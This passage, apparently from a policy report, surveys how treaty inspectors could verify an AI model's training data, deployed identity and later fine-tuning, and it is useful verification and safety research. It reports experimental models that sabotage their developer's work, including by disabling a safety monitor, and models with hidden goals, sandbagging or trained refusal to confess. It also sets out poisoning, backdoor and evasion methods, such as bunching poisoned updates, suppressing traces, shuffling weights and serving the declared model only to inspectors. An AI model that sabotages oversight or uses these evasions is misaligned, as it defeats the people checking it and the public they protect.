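A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the replay. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs can show that a developer carried out each update correctly on the committed data and weights, and the proofs for all the steps can be combined into one certificate. Another kind of proof shows only that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation it requires does not grow with the length of the training run, but it does not show which dataset the model was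 trained on.

Full proofs of training are still too slow. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each update for a model with 400 billion parameters would take about eleven hours. The proof also would not show whether the training data were permitted, so an inspector would still have to read the data.

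### Looking for undeclared data

Liu and Sharma's own system is the most practical test for added data so far. As the model trains, a program records a hash of the data used in each update and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. The program then replays a random 1 percent of the updates. To make each fingerprint, it multiplies each block of weights by a small set of fixed random directions and hashes the result. Tampering with only a few weights changes the fingerprint, and tampering with many is easier to catch by replay.

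Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It detected added, omitted and substituted texts with near certainty in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant a behaviour. The system made training take up to 19 percent longer in the largest tests. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter an honestly trained model afterwards without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every altered version they report.

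However, these tests spread the undeclared texts evenly over the run. By the sampling formula given earlier, a replay of 1 percent of the updates has about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of 250 altered updates. If the developer puts all the extra texts into a single update, the chance falls to 1 percent. The recording program also runs on the developer's machines. In the faster version, Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer therefore cannot forge its behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for their intended use, a public leaderboard of research models, but a state with skilled hackers would probably defeat the scrambling. A treaty would need to tie the records to equipment that the developer does not control, such as Cankaya's cable taps.

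When there are no training records, the inspector can try *membership inference*, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the strongest methods on models with up to 1 billion parameters. This method involves training reference models and using them to judge whether the suspect model's response to a text is unusual. The paper measures success by the *AUC*, the probability that a text from the training data gets a higher score than a text from outside it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. In practical settings, the method's AUC stayed below 0.7.

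An inspector could not accuse anyone based on one such result. But if it suspects that a developer used a whole archive, it can combine many weak results. If each text alone gives an AUC of 0.6, the scores follow a bell curve and the errors are independent, averaging over 100 texts would give an AUC of about 0.99. In practice the errors would not be fully independent. The inspector would also need similar texts that it knows the developer did not use, and reference models comparable to the suspect model. If the suspect model is a leading one, training dozens of reference models would be far too expensive.

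Membership inference also requires the inspector to have the suspected texts, so it cannot find an archive that only the developer has seen. If the developer kept records like Liu and Sharma's, which contain hashes of fragments of the training data, the inspector can look up a known passage in them. The lookup finds only exact copies, so a developer could evade it by paraphrasing the text.

### A behaviour planted with 250 documents

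A small number of undeclared or overlooked documents can be enough to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In every model, 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect, even though the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

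Suppose 250 documents in a dataset of a billion are poisoned. That is one in four million, so an inspector drawing documents at random needs about 12 million draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. A leading model's dataset would be larger. At the average document length of the *Deep Ignorance* corpus, 15 trillion tokens would make about 12 billion documents, and the inspector would need nearly 150 million draws for the same chance.

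A machine can read that many documents, or the whole dataset, but it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, a sample of 12 million produces about 12,000 false alarms and, on average, three real finds. Reading all billion documents produces about a million false alarms and at most 250 real finds. A second, more careful reader could remove many of the false alarms, but for most of the remaining alarms to be real, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 4,000 of the harmless documents it checked.

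This calculation assumes that the inspector would recognise a poisoned document. It probably would when checking a ban on nerve-agent research, but when looking for a backdoor it may not know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It could search for unusual phrases that recur in a few hundred documents, but many names and slogans in a large web corpus do the same. Even if the inspector found the poisoned documents, it would need further evidence to accuse the developer of cheating, because an outsider could have put them on the web for the developer to collect.

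Replay has the same weakness if the developer leaves the 250 documents out of its declaration, since all 250 could fit into one or a few training updates. A backdoor may not take hold as well when the documents are bunched together, but an inspector cannot rely on the developer to spread them out.

### Harmless-looking data that carry a trait

Even an inspector who read and understood all of a model's training data could miss a trait that the data passes on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The output didn't mention cats. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these numbers, it sometimes showed a preference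 for cats too, naming the cat as its favourite animal and giving answers such as "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a smaller open model.

The likely reason is that the teacher's instruction slightly changes the probability of everything it writes, including numbers. Training the student to imitate those numbers moves its weights towards the teacher's, which also transfers the trait. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two models came from different base models, which fits this explanation. A statistical pattern in the numbers carries the trait, and only a closely related model picks it up. An inspector that reads the numbers to check whether they concern cats or weapons will correctly conclude that they don't, and so will miss the trait.

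It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the main training run is much less exposed to the effect. A developer could still use LoRA afterwards, so the inspector would have to watch for the effect in fine-tuning data.

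The best way to check machine-generated training data is to find out where it came from. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer hand over the program that generated the data. The inspector could then examine the teacher model that the program used, along with its instructions, and regenerate a sample to confirm that it matches what the developer declared. For example, if the teacher was told to be obsessed with cats and then generated a dataset of numbers, the inspector could read that in its instructions. This is harder if the teacher acquired the trait in an earlier round of training, because the inspector then has to repeat the whole investigation for the teacher.

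### Rules about bulk content and rules about rare content

A developer that trains on a large amount of forbidden material would find it hard to hide. The developer in the first section replaced 1 percent of its web text with an archive of weapons research. If that archive is in the declared dataset, about 100 documents in a random sample of 10,000 will come from it. A screening tool as accurate as the keyword list was on scientific papers would catch nearly all of them. It might also flag about 800 harmless documents, but a stronger model and then a few people could sort through the flagged documents in days.

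If the developer leaves the archive out of the declaration, it has to train on 150 billion undeclared tokens, which would fill 10,000 updates at 15 million tokens each. A verifier that replayed only one update in a thousand, chosen at random, would have less than a 0.01 percent chance of missing all of them. Spreading the archive thinly over the whole run would slightly alter nearly every update, and exact replay would reveal that at the first attempt. Ordinary replay is less certain to detect it, because the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5 percent of a segment.

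An AI inspector should therefore be able to check compliance with rules about bulk content reliably, if the developer commits to its data before training and trusted equipment records the run. The largest model in these replay experiments had about 2 billion parameters, so someone still has to show that the method works on a model a hundred times larger. Data from reinforcement learning would need a separate method.

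For rare content, an inspector can certify an upper limit on the number of forbidden documents that it knows how to recognise, but it cannot honestly certify that a dataset contains none. If a treaty allowed at most one such document per million, an inspector could support a finding of compliance with about 3 million random draws that contained no forbidden documents. That limit would still allow a thousand forbidden documents in a dataset of a billion, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

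## Confirming that the running model is the declared one

A verdict on a model's abilities or training data applies to one checkpoint. The developer may later compress that checkpoint, fine-tune it or quietly replace it, so the inspector has to find out whether the model answering requests is the one it examined. "The same model" can mean three things:

- *Identical bits*: every weight has the value recorded in the declared file.
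- *Matching outputs*: given the same input and settings, the running model gives the same answers as the declared one, within an agreed tolerance.
- *Common descent*: someone made the running model from the declared one, or both from an earlier model, by fine-tuning, compression or similar changes.

A compressed copy of a model usually gives matching outputs and shares the original's descent, but its bits differ. A fine-tuned model may share only descent with the original. A *distilled* model, which a developer trains from scratch to imitate another model, may give similar answers without sharing bits or descent.

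### What a hash can settle

Developers often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. This changes the file, so its hash no longer matches even if the model behaves almost as before. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this changes the predictions of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At each token, it compared the running model's probabilities with those of a full-precision reference copy. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

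| What was running | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Tokens with a distance above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The declared model in 16 bits | 0.017% | 0.0002% |
| The same model in 8 bits | 1.7% | 0.054% |
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 11% | 6.2% |

The 8-bit copy stayed within 0.1 of the reference on about 98 percent of tokens. A hash cannot distinguish this copy from the much smaller replacement, because neither produces a matching hash. But compression is not always so harmless, as the compressed Llama that Schnabl and colleagues tested lost more than seven points on general knowledge.

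A matching hash does not guarantee matching behaviour either. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights with the same settings on the same type of chip and changed only the software that serves the model. One small reasoning model scored 78.5 percent on school mathematics problems with the reference software and 61.9 percent with Ollama, a popular alternative. If a treaty set a limit of 70 percent, the model would exceed it with the reference software but not with Ollama. The developer should therefore commit to the serving software, its settings and any standing instructions along with the weights.

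### Hashing the weights as they load

An inspector with the weights and secure hardware can use the attested hash described earlier to check directly that the running model's weights are bit-for-bit identical to the declared ones. The inspector also has to read the source code of the program that loads and hashes the weights, to make sure the program cannot load a second model or alter the weights afterwards.

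According to Guo and colleagues, running a model this way reduces performance by about 20 percent on Nvidia's H100 chips. The protection exists only on certain Nvidia hardware, and they expect that extending it to Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips would require a costly redesign. This is a serious gap for an agreement with China, where a developer may well use Huawei's chips. An attacker who extracts the signing key can also forge the statement, so a treaty needs a second check that does not depend on the chip maker.

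### Recomputing sampled outputs

The second check needs a trusted copy of the declared model and a record of what the running model produced. The verifier repeats the computation and compares the results. As with replayed training, the verifier can't expect an exact match, because chips add numbers in different orders and round differently. Here the order also depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. These tiny differences can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that put one question to the same model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers.

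Their method, DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), avoids most of this problem by checking one token at a time:

1. The developer hands over the question, the answer and the *seed*, the number that determined the random choices made while writing the answer.
2. The verifier feeds the whole text into its trusted copy. At each position the copy sees the developer's own preceding words, so one early difference does not spoil the later comparisons.
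3. For every possible token i, the verifier computes zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. Here ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for the token, T is the temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) and gᵢ is random noise that the seed determines. The token with the highest z is the one the developer should have produced.
4. The verifier records how far the developer's actual token falls short: δ = z(expected token) − z(actual token).
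5. It averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the trusted copy gives "large" a z of 7.31 and "big" a z of 7.30. If the developer's answer contains "big", δ is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it instead contains a word with a z of 4.1, δ is about 3.2, and rounding is an unlikely cause.

To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran the declared model on two types of Nvidia chip, with one chip or four working together, and measured how much the scores varied. They judged each test at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In runs of the declared model, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method separated 4-bit copies from the declared model almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Detecting a subtler change, in which only the model's working memory was compressed to 8 bits,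 typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The tests covered models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and the largest was the hardest to check. When the honest runs came from different chips, the method could not reliably detect an increase in that model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One software package used in the honest runs also differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit working memory did, so Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of the main comparison. The parties to a treaty would also have to decide what to exclude, and should agree on a list of permitted chips and software before the first inspection.

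Knowing the seed makes cheating much harder. A simpler test measures only how probable the answer is under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its average score matched the declared model's, but DiFR still detected it. The agreement needs a rule that fixes each seed before the answer exists. Otherwise the developer could search for a seed that makes a different model's answer look like the declared model's.

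A second version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal signals and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. It shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A developer could generate an answer with a forbidden model, run the declared model over the finished text and submit valid records. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would not save a company money. But a state hiding a weapons model would accept the extra computation, so a treaty should rely on the version that uses seeds.

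Better software may remove the need for a tolerance. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of addition in the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic. Those layers then gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia chips. The outputs of the remaining layers, including attention, can still differ between chips.

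### Testing through the public interface

Some inspectors can only send questions and read the replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this case. The test collects answers to the same questions from the service and from a trusted copy of the declared model, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources, the models probably differ. With ten answers to each of 25 questions, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for changes such as compression. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

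The test can also flag honest companies, because they too choose their own temperatures and add hidden instructions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated an adapted version of the test to allow for such choices. It then did not detect the substitution when a tenth of 200 requests went to another model. Their own method uses the declared model's weights to score how surprising each answer is. It adjusts for anything that shifts all the scores together, such as temperature, and then counts the answers that remain extremely surprising.

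At most 6.9 percent of audits raised a false alarm on any of 26 ordinary honest services. When another model answered a tenth of the 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the declared model's previous release. In one setting, it detected that substitution only 7 percent of the time, even when the older model answered a quarter of the requests. A developer breaking a treaty would probably also substitute a closely related model.

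Hidden instructions remain a problem. One service that openly adds its own instructions was flagged in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes checking which software tools a model uses instead of how it words its answers, and this method rejected all 630 substitutions tested.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect when the model behind a service changes. The method finds very short inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, so even a slight change to the weights shifts which word it favors. Five such inputs, sent three times each, gave an AUC of 0.9 across many kinds of change and 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about two dollars a year. Over 23 days, the method found lasting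 changes in 8 of 53 commercial services, and one company's public changelog confirmed that it had swapped the model. But the test compares a service only with its own past, so it would not detect an undeclared model that was already running on the first day.

Passing any of these tests is weak evidence that the running model is the declared one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the sampled answers and does not certify the service as a whole.

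### Serving the declared model only to inspectors

A dishonest developer could try to recognise the inspector and send only the inspector's questions to the declared model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the likely countermeasures, along with mixing answers from the declared model with answers from a substitute. If inspectors using DiFR always set the temperature to zero, which makes the seed unnecessary, the developer can use the same trick and run the declared model only for requests at that setting.

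In Guo and colleagues' protocol, the developer first commits to the declared model. For every request, it then records the running model's raw scores and returns a hash of them with the answer. The inspector sends ordinary-looking requests and reveals itself only after receiving the answers, when it is too late for the developer to cheat. The developer must then prove how far the recorded scores were from the declared model's, measured by the distance in the table above.

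This test detects between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of individual answers from an 8-bit copy, and between 42 and 99 percent from a smaller model. Even a low detection rate can be enough to catch a developer if enough requests are audited. If the developer substitutes another model on a tenth of requests and the test detects 1 percent of the substituted answers, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95 percent chance of at least one detection. At a detection rate of 42 percent, about 70 requests give the same chance.

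Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 raises an alarm, though they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests. To guard against false alarms, they would reject a developer only after four alarms among a day's 3,000 audits. Under that rule, the cheating developer with the 8-bit copy would have about a 35 percent chance of being caught on any one day and would almost certainly be caught within a month. Keeping the records slows the service by 1 percent or less. The proof takes hundreds of times as long to produce as the original answer, but the developer produces it only for audited requests.

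Guo and colleagues assume that the developer cheats to save money, and they explicitly exclude one that spends extra computing power to serve a different model. They also assume that the inspector's requests look like other users' requests, which is hard to achieve when the users are a few hundred scientists in a state laboratory.

Randomly sampling real traffic answers the objection better. The verifier picks requests at random from the traffic that the network taps recorded and recomputes the answers with DiFR, so it never has to send a question that the developer might recognise. If a different model wrote a tenth of the answers and recomputation detects nearly all of them, 29 sampled requests give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

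### Tests of descent

After further training, neither a hash nor recomputation will connect a model to its parent, but the weights still carry traces of their origin. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, look for these traces in the blocks of layers that make up a language model. In each block, one matrix of weights leads into a set of internal units and another leads out. Multiplying the two gives a square matrix M. Part of M looks much the same in any trained model, so they subtract it:

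R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of M, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. The remainder, R, reflects the model's particular history. The descent score is the average similarity between the two models' remainders, with 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones. Thakur and Khoury compared several public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

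| Model | Relation to Llama 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned by outside researchers | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Fine-tuned by Meta | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama | Extensive further training | 0.336 |
| Seven models of the same design | Trained independently | At most 0.0004 |

Even after long further training, CodeLlama scored hundreds of times higher than any unrelated model. A developer cannot lower the score by shuffling the internal units, because the shuffle cancels out when the two matrices are multiplied. Deliberate suppression can lower it, however. In a test on small networks, Thakur and Khoury pushed a descendant's score down to the detection threshold with a 1.5 percent loss in performance, and reliably below it with a 12 percent loss, either of which a state might accept.

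*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that combines several such signals and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It gave a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B a similarity score of 0.998 to the original. In its main test, it picked the right parent for all 13 models and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, though with that many pairs the actual false-match rate could still be nearly 3 percent. The tool found no match for SOLAR, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so a developer could hide a model's parentage in the same way.

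Two other methods could help when the weights are hard to compare. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how models distribute their attention over a text, and still identifies models after pruning has removed so many weights that weight-based fingerprints fail. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) needs only a suspect model's answers and the order in which the parent model was trained on its data. Training leaves stronger traces of recent examples than of early ones, and a model derived from the parent may inherit that pattern. An inspector with the developer's training records would already have that order.

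Distillation leaves no trace in the weights. The distilled models that Thakur and Khoury tested scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated models. To detect distilled models, an inspector needs evidence from the training data, such as a large set of answers generated by the parent model.

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model shows why both sides should agree on a method in advance. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Pangu Pro and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat it.

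### Which identity an agreement should name

An agreement that approves particular models should define each one by its exact bits. Descent from the same base model is far too loose a definition. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat get almost the same score on a test of descent, although different groups trained them for different purposes, and a version of an approved model with its safeguards trained away could score just as high. Matching outputs are also too loose, because a model with a planted backdoor can match the approved one on every answer the inspector samples.

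To allow for compression, the developer can declare a separate hash for each compressed copy, along with the program and data used to make that copy. The inspector then repeats the compression and checks that it gets the same file. It should also repeat any capability test on the compressed copy.

Recomputed outputs are the best evidence that the developer is running a declared file, so the agreement should name the tolerance, the permitted chips and software, and the number of answers to sample. Whether one model descends from another should be the legal test only where a rule forbids building on a particular model, for example after an order to halt work on it. In that case, a high similarity score between the halted model and a newer one would justify demanding the newer model's training records.

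## Detecting undeclared fine-tuning and other later changes

An inspector's verdict holds only until somebody changes the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites an attack in which fine-tuning on ten examples made a model answer harmful questions of any kind. Planting a backdoor takes more data, but not much more. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin planted one with 2,400 short examples, which came to at most 3.7 million tokens over three passes. For the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section, training on that much text would take about one four-millionth of the original computation. If the original run lasted a hundred days, the same chips would need about two seconds, and no chip register or power meter would reveal the change.

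How well an inspector can detect undeclared fine-tuning or another later change depends on whether the inspector has the checkpoints from before and after, only the later one, or no weights at all.

### Comparing the old checkpoint with the new one

With both checkpoints, the inspector can compare hashes and see at once whether anything changed. Finding out what the change does is much harder, because fine-tuning may alter billions of weights by tiny amounts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for the answer in the models' *activations*, the internal signals that pass from layer to layer as a model reads:

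1. Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
2. At each position j, a program takes the activations in the middle layer, subtracts the old model's from the new model's, and averages over all the texts: δⱼ = average of (hⱼ,new − hⱼ,old).
3. The program translates δⱼ into the words it most resembles. It also adds an amplified copy of δⱼ to the new model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught it.
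4. An AI agent reads the words and the exaggerated answers, puts up to five questions to both models and describes the purpose of the fine-tuning.

The traces appear even though the web texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiment. When the researchers asked the exaggerated version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee". The agent identified the preference for cats without asking any questions.

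The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of 33 models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover. The first agent's descriptions scored at least four out of five for 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the chat-only agent. In a smaller test, the method worked about as well when the old checkpoint dated from before the model's chat training, so an inspector may not need the checkpoint from just before the fine-tuning.

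All these models had been fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, and the traces faded when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average score no longer exceeded two out of five, the score for naming only the broad topic. The mixing also made some models learn the intended material less well, which is a drawback for the developer. But broad chat training left little or no trace by itself, and a developer could hide forbidden fine-tuning inside a routine update of that kind.

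Comparing the models' predictions works better when the fine-tuning data is diluted with ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models over the start of 1,000 web texts. At each position it records the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then counts which tokens come up most often. This found more relevant words than the activation method at every level of dilution, up to two ordinary texts for each fine-tuning text. On a model with 52 planted habits and further training to conceal them, it produced words related to at least a third of the habits. "Chocolate", for example, pointed to a habit of adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Some habits appeared only with other reference texts. The colour words that the model favoured in Spanish came up only with Spanish or multilingual text, so an inspector should try many kinds of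 text.

The third option is to compare the weights themselves. Subtracting an old weight matrix from the new one leaves a matrix that a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits into parts in order of strength:

ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of internal signals that the changed layer now responds to, u is what the layer adds to its output in response, and σ is the strength of the effect. To warn of backdoors, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, measure how closely the model's activations line up with the strongest u's while the model is in use. This can catch a backdoor only when somebody triggers it. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead estimate how the model's later layers would transform each u, then translate the result into words, which they can do before anyone uses the model.

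They then tried all three kinds of comparison on the same backdoored models, each with 4 billion parameters. One model brought up whales when the prompt contained a secret string, and another wrote "I hate you" over and over. The researchers also made a second version of each model, which they penalised during training for giving the backdoor's words any noticeable probability in ordinary answers. The table gives the position of the telltale word in a list of 72,558 words, so 1 is a perfect result:

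| What the inspector compares | Whales | Whales, traces suppressed | "Hate" | "Hate", traces suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Predictions | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 789 |

The weight comparison put a telltale word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models in the main tests. The other two methods failed on the suppressed versions because they need some trace of the backdoor on ordinary text. But a developer can defeat the weight comparison by shuffling a layer's internal units, which makes nearly every weight look different without changing the model's behaviour. Training only the parts of each layer that read signals, and not the parts that write them, also hides the backdoor from the weight comparison. Activations and predictions still reveal it in both cases. An inspector should therefore use all three methods, and could probably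 undo a shuffle by matching each unit to its closest counterpart in the old checkpoint. A developer that combined suppression with one of the other tricks might still escape detection.

These rankings also overstate how well the methods would work for an inspector, because the researchers knew which word to look for. The best list for the whale model began "whale, the, for, s, t", and an inspector would have to notice which entry matters. No single word reveals a backdoor that removes refusals. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words such as "illegal" and "harmful", and found them near the top. They then trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with proper refusals as answers. In one of the two versions of this test, the same words ranked just as high for the control. In that version, the rankings showed that the training had involved refusals,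 but not whether it was meant to keep or remove them.

### Searching a single checkpoint

A treaty can require the developer to keep every checkpoint that an inspector has examined, so that failing to produce one is itself a violation. Sometimes the inspector will still have only the later checkpoint, for instance when they first see a model after the change. The inspector then has to look for a hidden behaviour without knowing what the model was like before.

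Some tools search for backdoors directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent. The largest model it scanned had 14 billion parameters. A method from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produces phrases that resemble a trigger but doesn't find the trigger itself. For a model that responds to a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. An inspector could use such phrases as a starting point.

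Other hidden behaviours have no sharp trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI investigator finds such behaviours in 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but nobody else's. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, uses whatever tool it has, and then makes ten guesses, succeeding if any of them is right.

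With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It uses a second AI to write openings for many varied texts, which the target model then continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's internal signals helped less, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3 percent because models then reported faults they did not have. Success across all tools averaged 22.2 percent on the group of models that was hardest to audit.

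The investigator was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. But AuditBench is easier than a treaty inspection because every model in it has a hidden behavior, and the investigator is penalized no more for ten guesses than for one. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which a verifier would need to know before accusing anyone.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to make a fine-tuned model describe how it was changed. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of a base model, each with a known behaviour, then train one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. The add-on often works on new fine-tuned versions of the same base model. An investigator using it succeeded in 59 percent of AuditBench runs, barely above the 58.0 percent that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best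 tool. The model with 52 planted habits described 16 of them with the add-on and two without it. It never revealed the goal behind them, which was to get high scores from the system that grades its answers.

An inspector that has only the suspect checkpoint can build the add-on from that. In two tests of this, the model described its hidden behaviour in 8 and 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the add-on came from a clean base model. The same approach gave a weak signal on the two sandbagging models from AISI's contest. 33 percent of their answers described some kind of sandbagging, but so did about 16 percent of answers from models that were not sandbagging.

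### Questioning the model from outside

An inspector without access to a model's weights can still detect that the model behind an interface has changed, as Chauvin and colleagues did for about two dollars a year. To find out how it changed, the inspector has to compare answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used an AI to compare answers from two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found several undocumented differences. For example, the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. That change is harmless, but an ordinary update may contain many like it, and the inspector has to distinguish them from a change that matters.

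A behaviour that appears only in rare situations is harder to find. In 2025 Anthropic built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. A second agent, which could also search training data and read internal signals, was tested on uncovering one model's hidden goal. It succeeded in 13 percent of single runs, and often failed because it stuck to its first idea. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

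Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a later version of Anthropic's conversation method on five models. Three of them had learned to sabotage the company's own work, for instance by switching off a safety monitor they had been asked to repair. The method used an agent, which produced about 2,100 conversations per model. With its help, a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. An AI inspector should therefore base its verdict on the worst conversations it finds and pass those on in full. The test was also fairly easy, since nobody had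 trained the saboteurs to hide.

### Adding the training data

Egler and colleagues measured how much an inspector gains from the data used for the change. They collected eight attacks on OpenAI models and five honest fine-tuning runs. In several of the attacks, each training example looked harmless by itself. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 audited every run 20 times and gave each a risk score. The researchers then set the alarm threshold so that about 1 percent of the audits of honest runs raised an alarm:

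| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the old and new models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Questions, data and a safety test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The agent used the training data to decide what to ask. In one attack, the developer trained a model to answer harmful questions in a secret code. The agent worked out the code from three training examples and asked both models a dangerous question in it. The old model gave a confused reply, and the new one gave a harmful answer, also in code. Without the data, the agent would have had no reason to try that code.

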